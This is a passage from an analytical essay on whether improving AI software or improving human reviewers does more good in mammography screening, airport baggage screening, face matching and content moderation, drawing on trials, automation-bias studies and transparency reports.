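Some signs suggest that early detection helped. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, most of them small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless, than the control group. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

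### Why the trial can't separate the AI from the readers

MASAI compares two workflows. The AI group differed from the other group in its risk scores, its marks, the number of readers and the instruction about the riskiest 1%, so the results can't be attributed to any single change. Because the same sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which one, differences in their skill can't explain the results. For the same reason, the trial can't show what more skill would have added. To find out, researchers would need to test both workflows with trained and untrained readers.

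The readers were already good. Fourteen of the sixteen had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. They often disagreed with the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women it placed in the highest-risk group. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls and, if most of those women were healthy, increased the number of false alarms by up to half. Lång and colleagues expect differences between radiologists to matter more than technical differences between AI systems, and caution that the results may not hold where readers have less experience.

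The radiologists may also have improved during the trial. Screening found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the other group in the interim analysis, and 29% more in the full trial. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other, among about 13,000 later participants in each. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were getting used to the AI and learning from the follow-up tests of women they recalled. If so, part of the gain came from training on the job, though the numbers are small enough that the change could be due to chance.

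Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the AI on the other group's mammograms. It can then compare how radiologists handled examinations with similar AI scores when they knew the score and when they didn't. This should show how the AI changed their judgement, but not how training would change it.

Results from elsewhere suggest that much of the benefit comes from the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which the AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, while one radiologist with the AI found 4% more. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with no significant change in recalls.

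However, a US clinic that used a later version of Transpara with one radiologist per examination saw no significant benefit, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. That study used three-dimensional mammograms and compared different years, so it isn't a direct test of the Swedish result. But a clinic with only one reader per examination can't save labour by removing a second reader.

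### What happens when the AI is wrong

MASAI's averages include both cases where the AI helped the readers and cases where it misled them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied the misleading cases in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

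When the suggestion was correct, all three groups of radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

These figures allow a rough comparison between better readers and a better system. The table shows what each group's overall accuracy would be if the AI improved but the group's accuracy on correct and on incorrect suggestions stayed the same.

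| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Inexperienced radiologists | Very experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the experiment | 61.7% | 71.3% |
| 15% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| 2% | 78.5% | 81.6% |

Halving the AI's errors from 30% to 15% would help inexperienced radiologists almost as much as giving them the skill of very experienced ones. At a 2% error rate, experience adds only about three points. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the better system, because people who work with a more reliable AI may check it less.

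The experiment also has limits. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the twelve with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read anyway. The AI was fictional, and no patient depended on the answers.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems by using a real AI's mistakes and including an unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms on their own, then read them again with AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

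Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less searching in these cases, 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain the whole drop. Readers may also have noticed some of the cancers but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

False marks did less damage. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI gave some of its marks low suspicion scores, which may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them before. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers without adding marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

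The study had only ten readers and a set deliberately full of AI mistakes, so it can't give a reliable figure for ordinary screening, but it does show the trade-off a screening programme faces. Suppose an AI fails to mark 20% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 points. Overall sensitivity then falls by 6.4 points, and readers must gain 8 points on the other 80% of cancers to offset the loss. Halving the AI's misses would reduce the loss to 3.2 points, and so would training that halved the drop in readers' sensitivity. The better AI would also mark cancers that it used to miss, which is a further advantage.

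A change in procedure might also reduce the loss. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends that readers form their own opinion before opening the AI's output, and calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on the AI's answer. MASAI's readers formed an opinion before seeing the AI's marks, but not before seeing its risk score. A falsely low score could therefore still have misled them, and no second radiologist would then have read the exam.

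### What better readers could add

Screening programmes try to improve readers in two main ways. Some use test sets, in which readers judge old mammograms with known outcomes and then see which cancers they missed. Many also set a minimum reading volume, because practice should make readers more accurate. Eleven of MASAI's sixteen radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

Comparing readers of different skill levels gives a rough idea of how much skill is worth, though it doesn't measure the effect of a training course. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014) found that an older CAD system raised sensitivity from 81.1% to 84.3% for breast radiologists and from 75.4% to 78.0% for residents. Without CAD, the gap between the two groups was about twice as large as the gain from the software, so residents with CAD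 still found fewer cancers than breast radiologists without it.

Newer AI can close such a gap. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a US study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, level with the specialists, whose rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11, so a lack of years in the job didn't cause the original gap. The gain didn't come from software alone, since specialists also reviewed suspicious cases that the first reader had cleared. Staff of the AI's maker led the study.

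The gain also came with more false alarms than in Sweden. The general radiologists recalled about 13 more women per 1,000, or about 11 for each extra cancer found. In MASAI, 83 extra recalls accompanied 76 extra cancers.

Another way to improve human reading is to have a second radiologist read each mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which adding a second radiologist found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one radiologist alone, but required a thousand more readings. MASAI's AI workflow found 1.4 more per 1,000 than two radiologists did, with about 920 fewer readings. The two figures come from different periods and populations, and finding a cancer doesn't always prevent harm. Even so, a programme that already uses two readers would get more from this AI workflow than it got from adding the second reader.

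It is less clear whether training can stop readers from following bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

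Interval cancers give a better idea of the most that training could achieve. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If that also holds for the 82 in MASAI's AI group, perfect readers would have caught about 16 to 25 of them. A 20-hour course for all sixteen radiologists would take 320 hours, a third of the reading time the AI workflow saved. If the course helped them catch a quarter of those visible cancers, they would find four to six cancers earlier.

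Such a course should use cancers that the AI failed to mark, since those are the ones readers are most likely to miss when they use it. Hospitals could collect these cases by regularly testing the AI on a set of their own cases. The radiologist Paola Clauser, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), thinks such tests are probably the most reliable protection against automation bias.

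## Airport baggage screening: what practice adds

Airport screeners look for something much rarer than breast cancer, and many will never see a real bomb at work. They inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide whether each bag can go through or needs a second search, in which a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. At busy times they have about four seconds per bag (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006, *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening*).

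Some X-ray machines also run software that looks for explosive material and draws a red frame around anything suspicious. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report that on machines that show a bag from several angles, the software typically marks 75–90% of explosives and raises a false alarm on 6–20% of bags without any. A person looks at every bag, so the review share is 100%. The screener's catch rate is the share of explosives they find among those the software fails to mark. The software doesn't look for guns or knives, so screeners have to find those without help.

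### Practice at a computer

Many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in real life, and few people know what a home-made bomb looks like in either. International rules therefore require screeners to train before they start and regularly afterwards, as *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* explains. One widely studied program, X-Ray Tutor, adapts to each person. It starts with threats seen from an easy angle in a fairly empty bag. As the screener improves, it rotates the threats, hides them behind other objects and fills the bags with more clutter. After each answer, the screener learns whether they were right, and the threat flickers on the screen. A 20-minute session covers 150 to 300 images.

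Researchers tested the program on 372 screeners at two mid-sized European airports. About half used X-Ray Tutor for 20 minutes a week, and the others spent the same time on conventional programs with fewer images and no adaptation. Everyone took the same test at the start, after three months and after six. It measured detection with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(share of threats found) − z(share of harmless bags flagged)

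Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A screener who finds 80% of threats and flags 10% of harmless bags has a d′ of about 2.1. A more suspicious screener who finds 90% and flags 20% has the same d′, so a higher d′ indicates greater skill rather than greater suspicion.

The two groups at each airport started with similar scores. After three months, or a little over four hours of practice, the average X-Ray Tutor user scored higher than about 85% of those using the conventional program. Scores rose further by six months, but most of the gain came in the first three. One conventional program didn't improve scores and the other improved them only slightly, so the benefit of the same hours of practice depends on the program. A four-year analysis of 5,717 screeners, funded by the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, also found strong improvement with X-Ray Tutor.

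Screeners improved most at finding bombs and least at finding knives. Before training, they were worst at finding bombs, but after six months they found them at least as well as guns. Every bomb in the test had a detonator, wires, a trigger, a power source and explosive, so screeners had several parts to recognise.

Real attackers don't choose objects from a training library, so half the threats in the test were not in X-Ray Tutor. For these, the three-month gain was about 77% as large as for practised threats at one airport and 70% at the other. However, each unpractised threat had a similar shape to a practised one. In a laboratory experiment, volunteers who had practised searching bags for knives did worse when the knives were unfamiliar. An alternative for unpredictable threats is to learn what harmless objects look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless'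 search training* (2021) taught novices to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item, and they could then search bags effectively by looking for anything that wasn't one of them.

Practice mainly helps people recognise what they are looking at. In the knife experiment, which tracked volunteers' eye movements, practice made them better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it, but they did not scan the bags more effectively. Timing data from a European airport fit this, since training had a particularly strong effect on the part of the task that doesn't involve searching.

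Adrian Schwaninger co-wrote most of the airport studies described here. He also chairs CASRA, the research centre that makes X-Ray Tutor, according to CASRA's *News & Newsletter*. The comparisons of X-Ray Tutor with rival programs would be more convincing if an independent team repeated them.

### Choosing people who can read a cluttered image

X-Ray Tutor users got better at detecting threats seen from awkward angles, but the gap in performance between awkward and easy angles didn't shrink. Hardmeier and colleagues argue that coping with rotation, overlap and clutter depends largely on a person's visual ability, which an airport can test before hiring. Their test shows applicants 256 black-and-white images for four seconds each. The only threats are guns and knives, so applicants need no special knowledge.

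Researchers compared 101 screeners hired using the selection test with 453 hired without it. The selected group did better on a separate test covering all kinds of prohibited items, even though they had been in the job for about a year on average and the others for nearly ten. They were also 14 years younger on average. After adjustment for age and experience, hiring method explained about 7% of the remaining variation in scores. The airport hired the two groups at different times, so other differences between them may have contributed.

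Among 86 working screeners, scores on the selection test correlated with detection on the job at 0.41. That makes it a useful predictor for a one-time test with 17 minutes of images. Many European airports now use such tests, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. Selection helps only when there are more applicants than jobs, and it improves the existing workforce only as people leave and are replaced.

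### Why rare threats get missed

Even well-trained and well-chosen screeners are subject to the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) report in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* that people can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in only 1–2% of images. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

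People who rarely find anything may stop searching too soon, demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or press the "clear" button out of habit. In one laboratory test, people who could correct their last answer caught many of these hasty mistakes. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) found that changing how often threats appeared changed how readily professional screeners raised an alarm. It also found no decline in their performance over an hour of screening, with or without breaks. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention doesn't seem to apply to this task, perhaps because a new bag arrives every few seconds.

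Most remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Kunar and colleagues found that splitting the search into parts didn't help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists others that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together, forcing them to answer more slowly and mixing in more common targets. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of images with many targets and telling them whether they were right. Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets better when different targets earned different rewards, although rarity still affected them more than reward did.

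Wolfe's team also tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags, as Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.

In the laboratory, the bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from greater suspicion. An airport may still want more suspicious screeners, because a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft and a false alarm only adds a few minutes of searching.

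### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports can use threat image projection to show screeners more threats while they work. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, the bag goes to a second search.

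The projections also give the airport a catch rate. Nobody knows how many real threats get through, but the machine records how many fictional ones it inserted and how many the screener found. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether this rate is a meaningful measure of how well screeners detect threats. They analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags.

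Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50% better odds of finding a real one, which for an average screener means a catch rate of about 85% instead of 79%. But the score overstates the true catch rate, because real items are harder to find. Screeners at an international airport judged about a third of the projected images to be unrealistic, in a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

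The scores became less informative as they rose. After two and a half years, the average was above 90%, which made it hard to tell good screeners from very good ones. At first, a score based on about 160 projections was reliable enough to justify sending a screener for extra training. By the last half-year it took 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The rise in scores may reflect real skill, or screeners may have come to recognise the same images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images. The system they studied also had no usable record of false alarms, so a screener could have raised their score by becoming more suspicious.

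### Who should clear the machine's alarms

Explosives-detection software analyses materials, while screeners mostly look for shapes. In an experiment at two international airports, experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without the software. The software improved their detection only of bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator to recognise. It substantially helped screeners with about a year's experience detect both. Good training therefore makes the software less useful for detecting complete bombs, but can't replace it for bare explosives.

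In some countries, screeners look at each area the software marks and decide whether it is harmless, while in others every marked bag goes straight to a second search (CASRA, *Science & Security*, 2019). In the same experiment, searching every marked bag gave better detection than letting screeners clear the alarms, with slightly more false alarms.

The reason is partly automation neglect. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated software of varying quality. When the software raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only three alarms in ten were right, screeners wrongly overrode about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. At real airports, alarms are far less likely to be right. If one bag in a million contains a bomb, software with a 7% false alarm rate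 raises about 70,000 false alarms for every bomb it could find.

Clearing alarms also distracts screeners from other threats. In the 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues gave 99 screeners software that marked 75% of bombs. Some screeners also saw red frames around harmless objects in bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Their detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower than that of screeners whose false alarms occurred only in harmless bags. All groups found 90–93% of the bombs. The screeners recognised most false alarms and still missed more knives, so a course in judging alarms might not solve the problem. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every marked bag to a second search, while screeners keep looking for all threats themselves.

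Under that rule, and assuming the second search always succeeds, the share of threats that escape is (1 − m)(1 − h), where m is the share the software marks and h is the share of the rest that the screener finds. The table compares raising m by 10 percentage points with raising h by the same amount. The 75% comes from the experiment, and the screeners' figures are invented for illustration.

| Threat | m | h | Escapes now | Better software | Better screeners |
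|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bomb | 75% | 80% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Bare explosive | 75% | 20% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| Knife | 0% | 70% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Improving the explosives software doesn't help catch knives, because it detects only explosives. For bare explosives, improving the software prevents more than three times as many escapes as improving the screeners. For complete bombs, the two improvements prevent nearly the same number of escapes, so the choice depends on what each one costs.

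Practice takes little working time. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had about 500 screeners by the end of the study, and its projections imply roughly 28,000 bags a day. If each screener practiced for twenty minutes a week, the total would be about 170 hours a week, or about four full-time jobs.

New computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. According to Huegli and colleagues, they can find at least 80% of explosives with false alarms on no more than 5% of bags. If the airport searched every marked bag and each search took three minutes, lowering the false alarm rate from 7% to 5% would save about 200 hours a week, slightly more than the practice takes. The 3D image also helps screeners more than a flat image of the same quality does, according to *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, a 2025 experiment by Latscha and colleagues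 that CASRA lists.

AI that recognises shapes is now extending automatic detection to guns and knives. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (2026) explains that their well-defined shapes make them suitable for it. Bombs hidden inside phones, laptops or pagers remain much harder to detect, because they vary so much and can look like ordinary devices. Practice on complete bombs may not help much with these either, since the parts that screeners learn to recognise are hidden among similar electronics. The new software is more promising for knives, because practice improved their detection least. If it marked half of them and every marked bag went to a second search, the share of knives missed in the table would fall from 30% to 15%.

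## Face matching: choosing people against training them

A few hours of the right practice made baggage screeners much better at recognising bombs, but comparing faces seems harder to teach. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, or whether a photograph matches a person at a desk. People do this easily with faces they know but badly with strangers. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, put the typical error rate in tests at 20–30% for both trained staff and novices.

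Software now often makes the first comparison. It converts each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity passes a chosen cutoff. At an automated border gate, it compares the traveller with the passport photo, and an officer can overrule it. In a passport office, it searches existing photos for faces like the applicant's, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the same person under another name. Police search mugshots for a suspect's face in much the same way.

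Face-matching software rarely errs on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The best system as of 30 March 2026 missed one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots, with a cutoff that allowed one false match in a million. Other products are weaker. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes one that ranked 112th at comparing border photos and missed about one true match in 93 at the same cutoff.

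Worse images produce many more errors. When a leading system matched kiosk photos to visa photos, it missed about one in 30, and surveillance footage is harder still. Among the ten best systems in NIST's March 2025 data, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

### Courses and years on the job

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office compare students standing at their desks with photos on a screen. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the false ones. The test was easier than real work, because the valid photos were only days old and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from a small, varied group of students. Officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service did not predict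 accuracy. In a second test, using pairs of photographs, officers took much longer than students and were no more accurate overall.

White and colleagues note that passport officers rarely find out whether they were right. A baggage screener who reacts to a fictional bomb learns the answer at once, but an officer who accepts an impostor will probably never hear about it.

Courses could supply the missing feedback, and all eleven that Towler and colleagues reviewed included practice exercises with answers. They tested four of the courses by comparing each group's scores before and after training with those of people who took a course with no known benefit for face matching.

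| Course | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No improvement on three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 Australian government staff | No improvement on three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 UK police trainees | Small gains on two tests, none on police casework images |

After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had improved, so an agency that judges training by asking trainees would keep paying for it. The three-day course did help people compare clear photographs. But on the casework images, which included blurred and pixelated faces, trainees scored 72% and the comparison group of students scored 71%.

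### Choosing people by test

White and colleagues found that some officers had perfect scores and others scored below 70%, on a test where guessing would give 50%. They recommended selecting staff for ability. One test they used, the Glasgow Face Matching Test, shows 40 pairs of faces for six seconds each. Testing 204 people this way would take about 14 hours in total, compared with roughly 100 working days for the half-day course.

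Officers who scored higher on the test were better at spotting false photos when the person stood in front of them, with a correlation of 0.43. Scores did not predict how well officers accepted valid photos, probably because nearly everyone did that well. With a correlation of this size, an employer who relied on one four-minute test would still misjudge many individuals, so employers should use several tests.

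People at the very top of the ability range are called super-recognisers. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared seven of them with students and forensic examiners on a test that imitates the passport-office search. The super-recognisers scored 76%, the examiners 69% and the students 46%. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who checked about 60 lists of candidates a day did no better than students on this kind of task. If an office could replace officers who perform at the students' level with super-recognisers, its error rate would fall from 54% to 24%. That estimate is rough because it is based on only seven super-recognisers, and few offices could find enough of them to fill every post.

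Employers also have to choose the right test. *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) found that researchers disagree about who counts as a super-recogniser and how to identify one. Some tests measure memory for faces, which only weakly predicts the ability to compare two faces side by side. A border agency needs people who can compare faces, so it should test that ability with images like those its officers see.

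The return from better officers can be large even when the software is excellent. Suppose a border gate wrongly accepts 2% of impostors and sends everyone it refuses to an officer, who accepts 14% of the impostors among them. If a is the gate's share and b the officer's, the share of impostors who get in is

a + (1 − a)b,

or 15.7%. Halving the gate's errors lowers this to 14.9%. Halving the officer's lowers it to 8.9%, and an officer who accepts only 2% lowers it to 4.0%. The gate's 2% is invented, and officers may be more suspicious of someone the gate has refused. But impostors would also be rarer than in the Sydney test, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when they are rare. The agency can't simply let every refusal stand, since the gate also refuses some honest travellers.

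### What a long apprenticeship may add

None of the four courses resembles the training of a forensic facial examiner, who learns under senior colleagues, gets regular feedback and may spend days or weeks on one comparison. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave 184 people 20 very difficult pairs of photographs. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong evidence of different people) to +3 (strong evidence of the same person). The accuracy scores use the same ranking measure as the lie-detection experiment, on which guessing would score 0.5.

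| Group | Median score alone | Median score after averaging ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 1.00 with four people |
| Reviewers trained for faster checks | 0.87 | 0.93 with two |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.98 with two |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 0.94 with seven |
| Students | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

The differences among the first three groups were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that examiners outperform talented people without training. Students also took the test in one sitting, while the other groups had three months. Every specialist group included someone who scored below the median student, which is a good reason to test people who already hold the job.

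Nobody knows how much of the examiners' accuracy comes from training. People with a talent for faces may choose the work, or employers may choose them. But Towler and colleagues note that examiners also do the task differently from novices. Examiners get more information from individual features, and turning the faces upside down reduces their accuracy less. The three-day trainees showed neither change. Towler and colleagues also cite an experiment in which weak performers did better on later tests after working in pairs with strong ones. Mentoring may therefore work where lectures don't, though no study has followed recruits through an apprenticeship.

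Examiners are also more cautious than super-recognisers about expressing certainty. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. In the 2018 test, examiners gave the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people. A court has reason to accept the examiners' slow method in return for that caution, but a passport office that needs 60 decisions a day from each officer can't use it, so selection is the more realistic way to improve its reviewers.

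### Averaging independent judgments

The last column of the table shows how much accuracy an organisation can gain without training anyone. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In the simplest model, two raters have unrelated mistakes and equally noisy ratings. If their detection scores (the d′ used for baggage screeners) are d₁ and d₂, the average of their ratings has a score of

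(d₁ + d₂) / √2.

Averaging the ratings of two equally good raters gives a d′ 1.41 times as high as either rater's. But if the weaker rater's d′ is less than 0.41 times the stronger rater's, the average is worse than the stronger rater's answer alone.

One of the two raters can be an algorithm. The algorithms in the 2018 study are now outdated, but they were already improving quickly. One from 2015 matched the median student, and the best from 2017 scored 0.96, above the median examiner. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's gave a median score of 1.00, better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

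*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) examined which people can still help a more accurate algorithm. It used old test results from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners, and an algorithm that scored about 0.95. Averaging a person's ratings with the algorithm's generally improved the result if the person scored at least 0.855. Most people who scored lower made it worse. A simple model puts this threshold lower, near 0.75, so people and the algorithm probably share some mistakes. Using the algorithm alone instead of pairing it with the weaker people raised the worst results, but average accuracy was similar to when everyone was paired with it.

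As the software improves, a reviewer needs a higher score to add anything. If the same relation held for a machine scoring 0.99, the reviewer would need about 0.94, slightly more than the median examiner scored in 2018. The two tests used different photographs, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

Most workplaces show the reviewer the machine's answer and give the reviewer the final say, which works much less well than averaging their answers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) analysed 101 people who used a simulated system that was right 97.6% of the time. Its advice raised their accuracy from 75.8% to 85.0%, so the final decisions still contained about six times as many errors as the system's own. People overturned correct answers and let wrong ones stand. In a further experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate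 system, those who trusted the system more gained more from it. Average accuracy with the system's help was again lower than the system's own, but a few people reached 100%.

Part of the problem is that reviewers see the machine's answer first. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that an earlier verdict shifted people's ratings whether it supposedly came from a computer or from another person. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people generally found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge a pair without one. An agency could have reviewers record their own rating before seeing the machine's, the order Pesapane recommends for mammograms, and then average the two ratings. This adds little work where a reviewer already looks at every case.

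### Who should review a very good algorithm

*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared six face-recognition systems with nearly 4,000 people. The systems' similarity judgments agreed most with those of people who scored highest on a standard test of face-recognition ability. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) reports that better recognisers matched the systems' judgments at least 15% more often. In *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026), Dobolyi says that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that reviewers need testing just as models do.

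Strong recognisers should therefore do the reviewing, since they will overturn fewer correct matches. But a reviewer who always agreed with the software would catch none of its errors. The study measured how closely people and algorithms agree about faces, so it can't show whether the best recognisers also notice the algorithms' mistakes. To find out, an agency would have to include its own software's mistakes in the selection test. It would also have to repeat the test when it changes software, because the six systems differed in how closely they agreed with people, and some of those differences depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

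### An arrest that review did not prevent

New York's police department has a specialist section that checks the quality of each image and reviews the software's matches. Under department rules, a match is only a lead and is not enough for an arrest. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists recounts that police arrested Trevis Williams for a crime he did not commit. The software had suggested him, and the victim then picked him out of a photo line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

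The victim's choice probably added little evidence, although it looked like independent confirmation. The software had put Williams forward because his face resembled the one in the image, so a witness was likely to see the resemblance too. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they treat the AI's reading of a shadow as independent of their own.

Better face matching might not have helped Williams if the two men looked alike, but comparing his height and weight with the victim's description would have raised serious doubt. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. As software gets better at comparing faces, reviewers can still add evidence such as height, an alibi, or whether the suspect was in the right city. Checking this evidence requires time and the authority to stop an arrest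 more than a talent for matching faces. Detroit now requires police to find corroborating evidence before they put someone the software has identified into a line-up.

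## Content moderation: volume, rules and the limits of human review

Social media companies have to moderate content, which means deciding which posts break their rules, but people can review only a small share of posts. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of everything users uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads in three months. If each video took 30 seconds to check, TikTok would need about 650,000 full-time moderators to review them all.

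### From upload to appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three main steps:

1. Software limits how fast an account can post, which hinders bots, and looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules.
2. AI also examines posts for violations it has never seen before. It can leave a post up, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a person.
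3. Reviewers work through the posts the AI has sent them and those that users have reported. Software moves a post up the queue if it could cause serious harm, is spreading fast or probably breaks a rule.

Users can appeal against a decision, and in the EU they can take the dispute to an outside body. Meta also estimates prevalence, meaning how common violations still are, by having samples of posts labelled.

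Between January and June 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The share varied widely between rules.

| Rule broken | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

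Spam and nudity are usually recognisable from the post itself. An insult may be bullying or a joke between friends, so reviewers have more to add when judging insults.

A high automated share of removals doesn't show that the AI is good. If Facebook dismissed every reviewer and changed nothing else, the automated share of bullying removals would rise from 15% to 100%, but the number of removals would fall by 85%.

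People handle all user reports that a post is illegal. Facebook received about 654,000 of these and removed or restricted the post in 19% of cases. It also received 401 reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations designated by national regulators, and removed the post in 79% of cases. The 79% excludes 339 unsuccessful reports that Meta couldn't assign to either Facebook or Instagram. If all of them concerned Facebook, the success rate would still be 43%. Reviewers can therefore act on more posts in the same time when the people who report them are good at it.

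### The mistakes that platforms count

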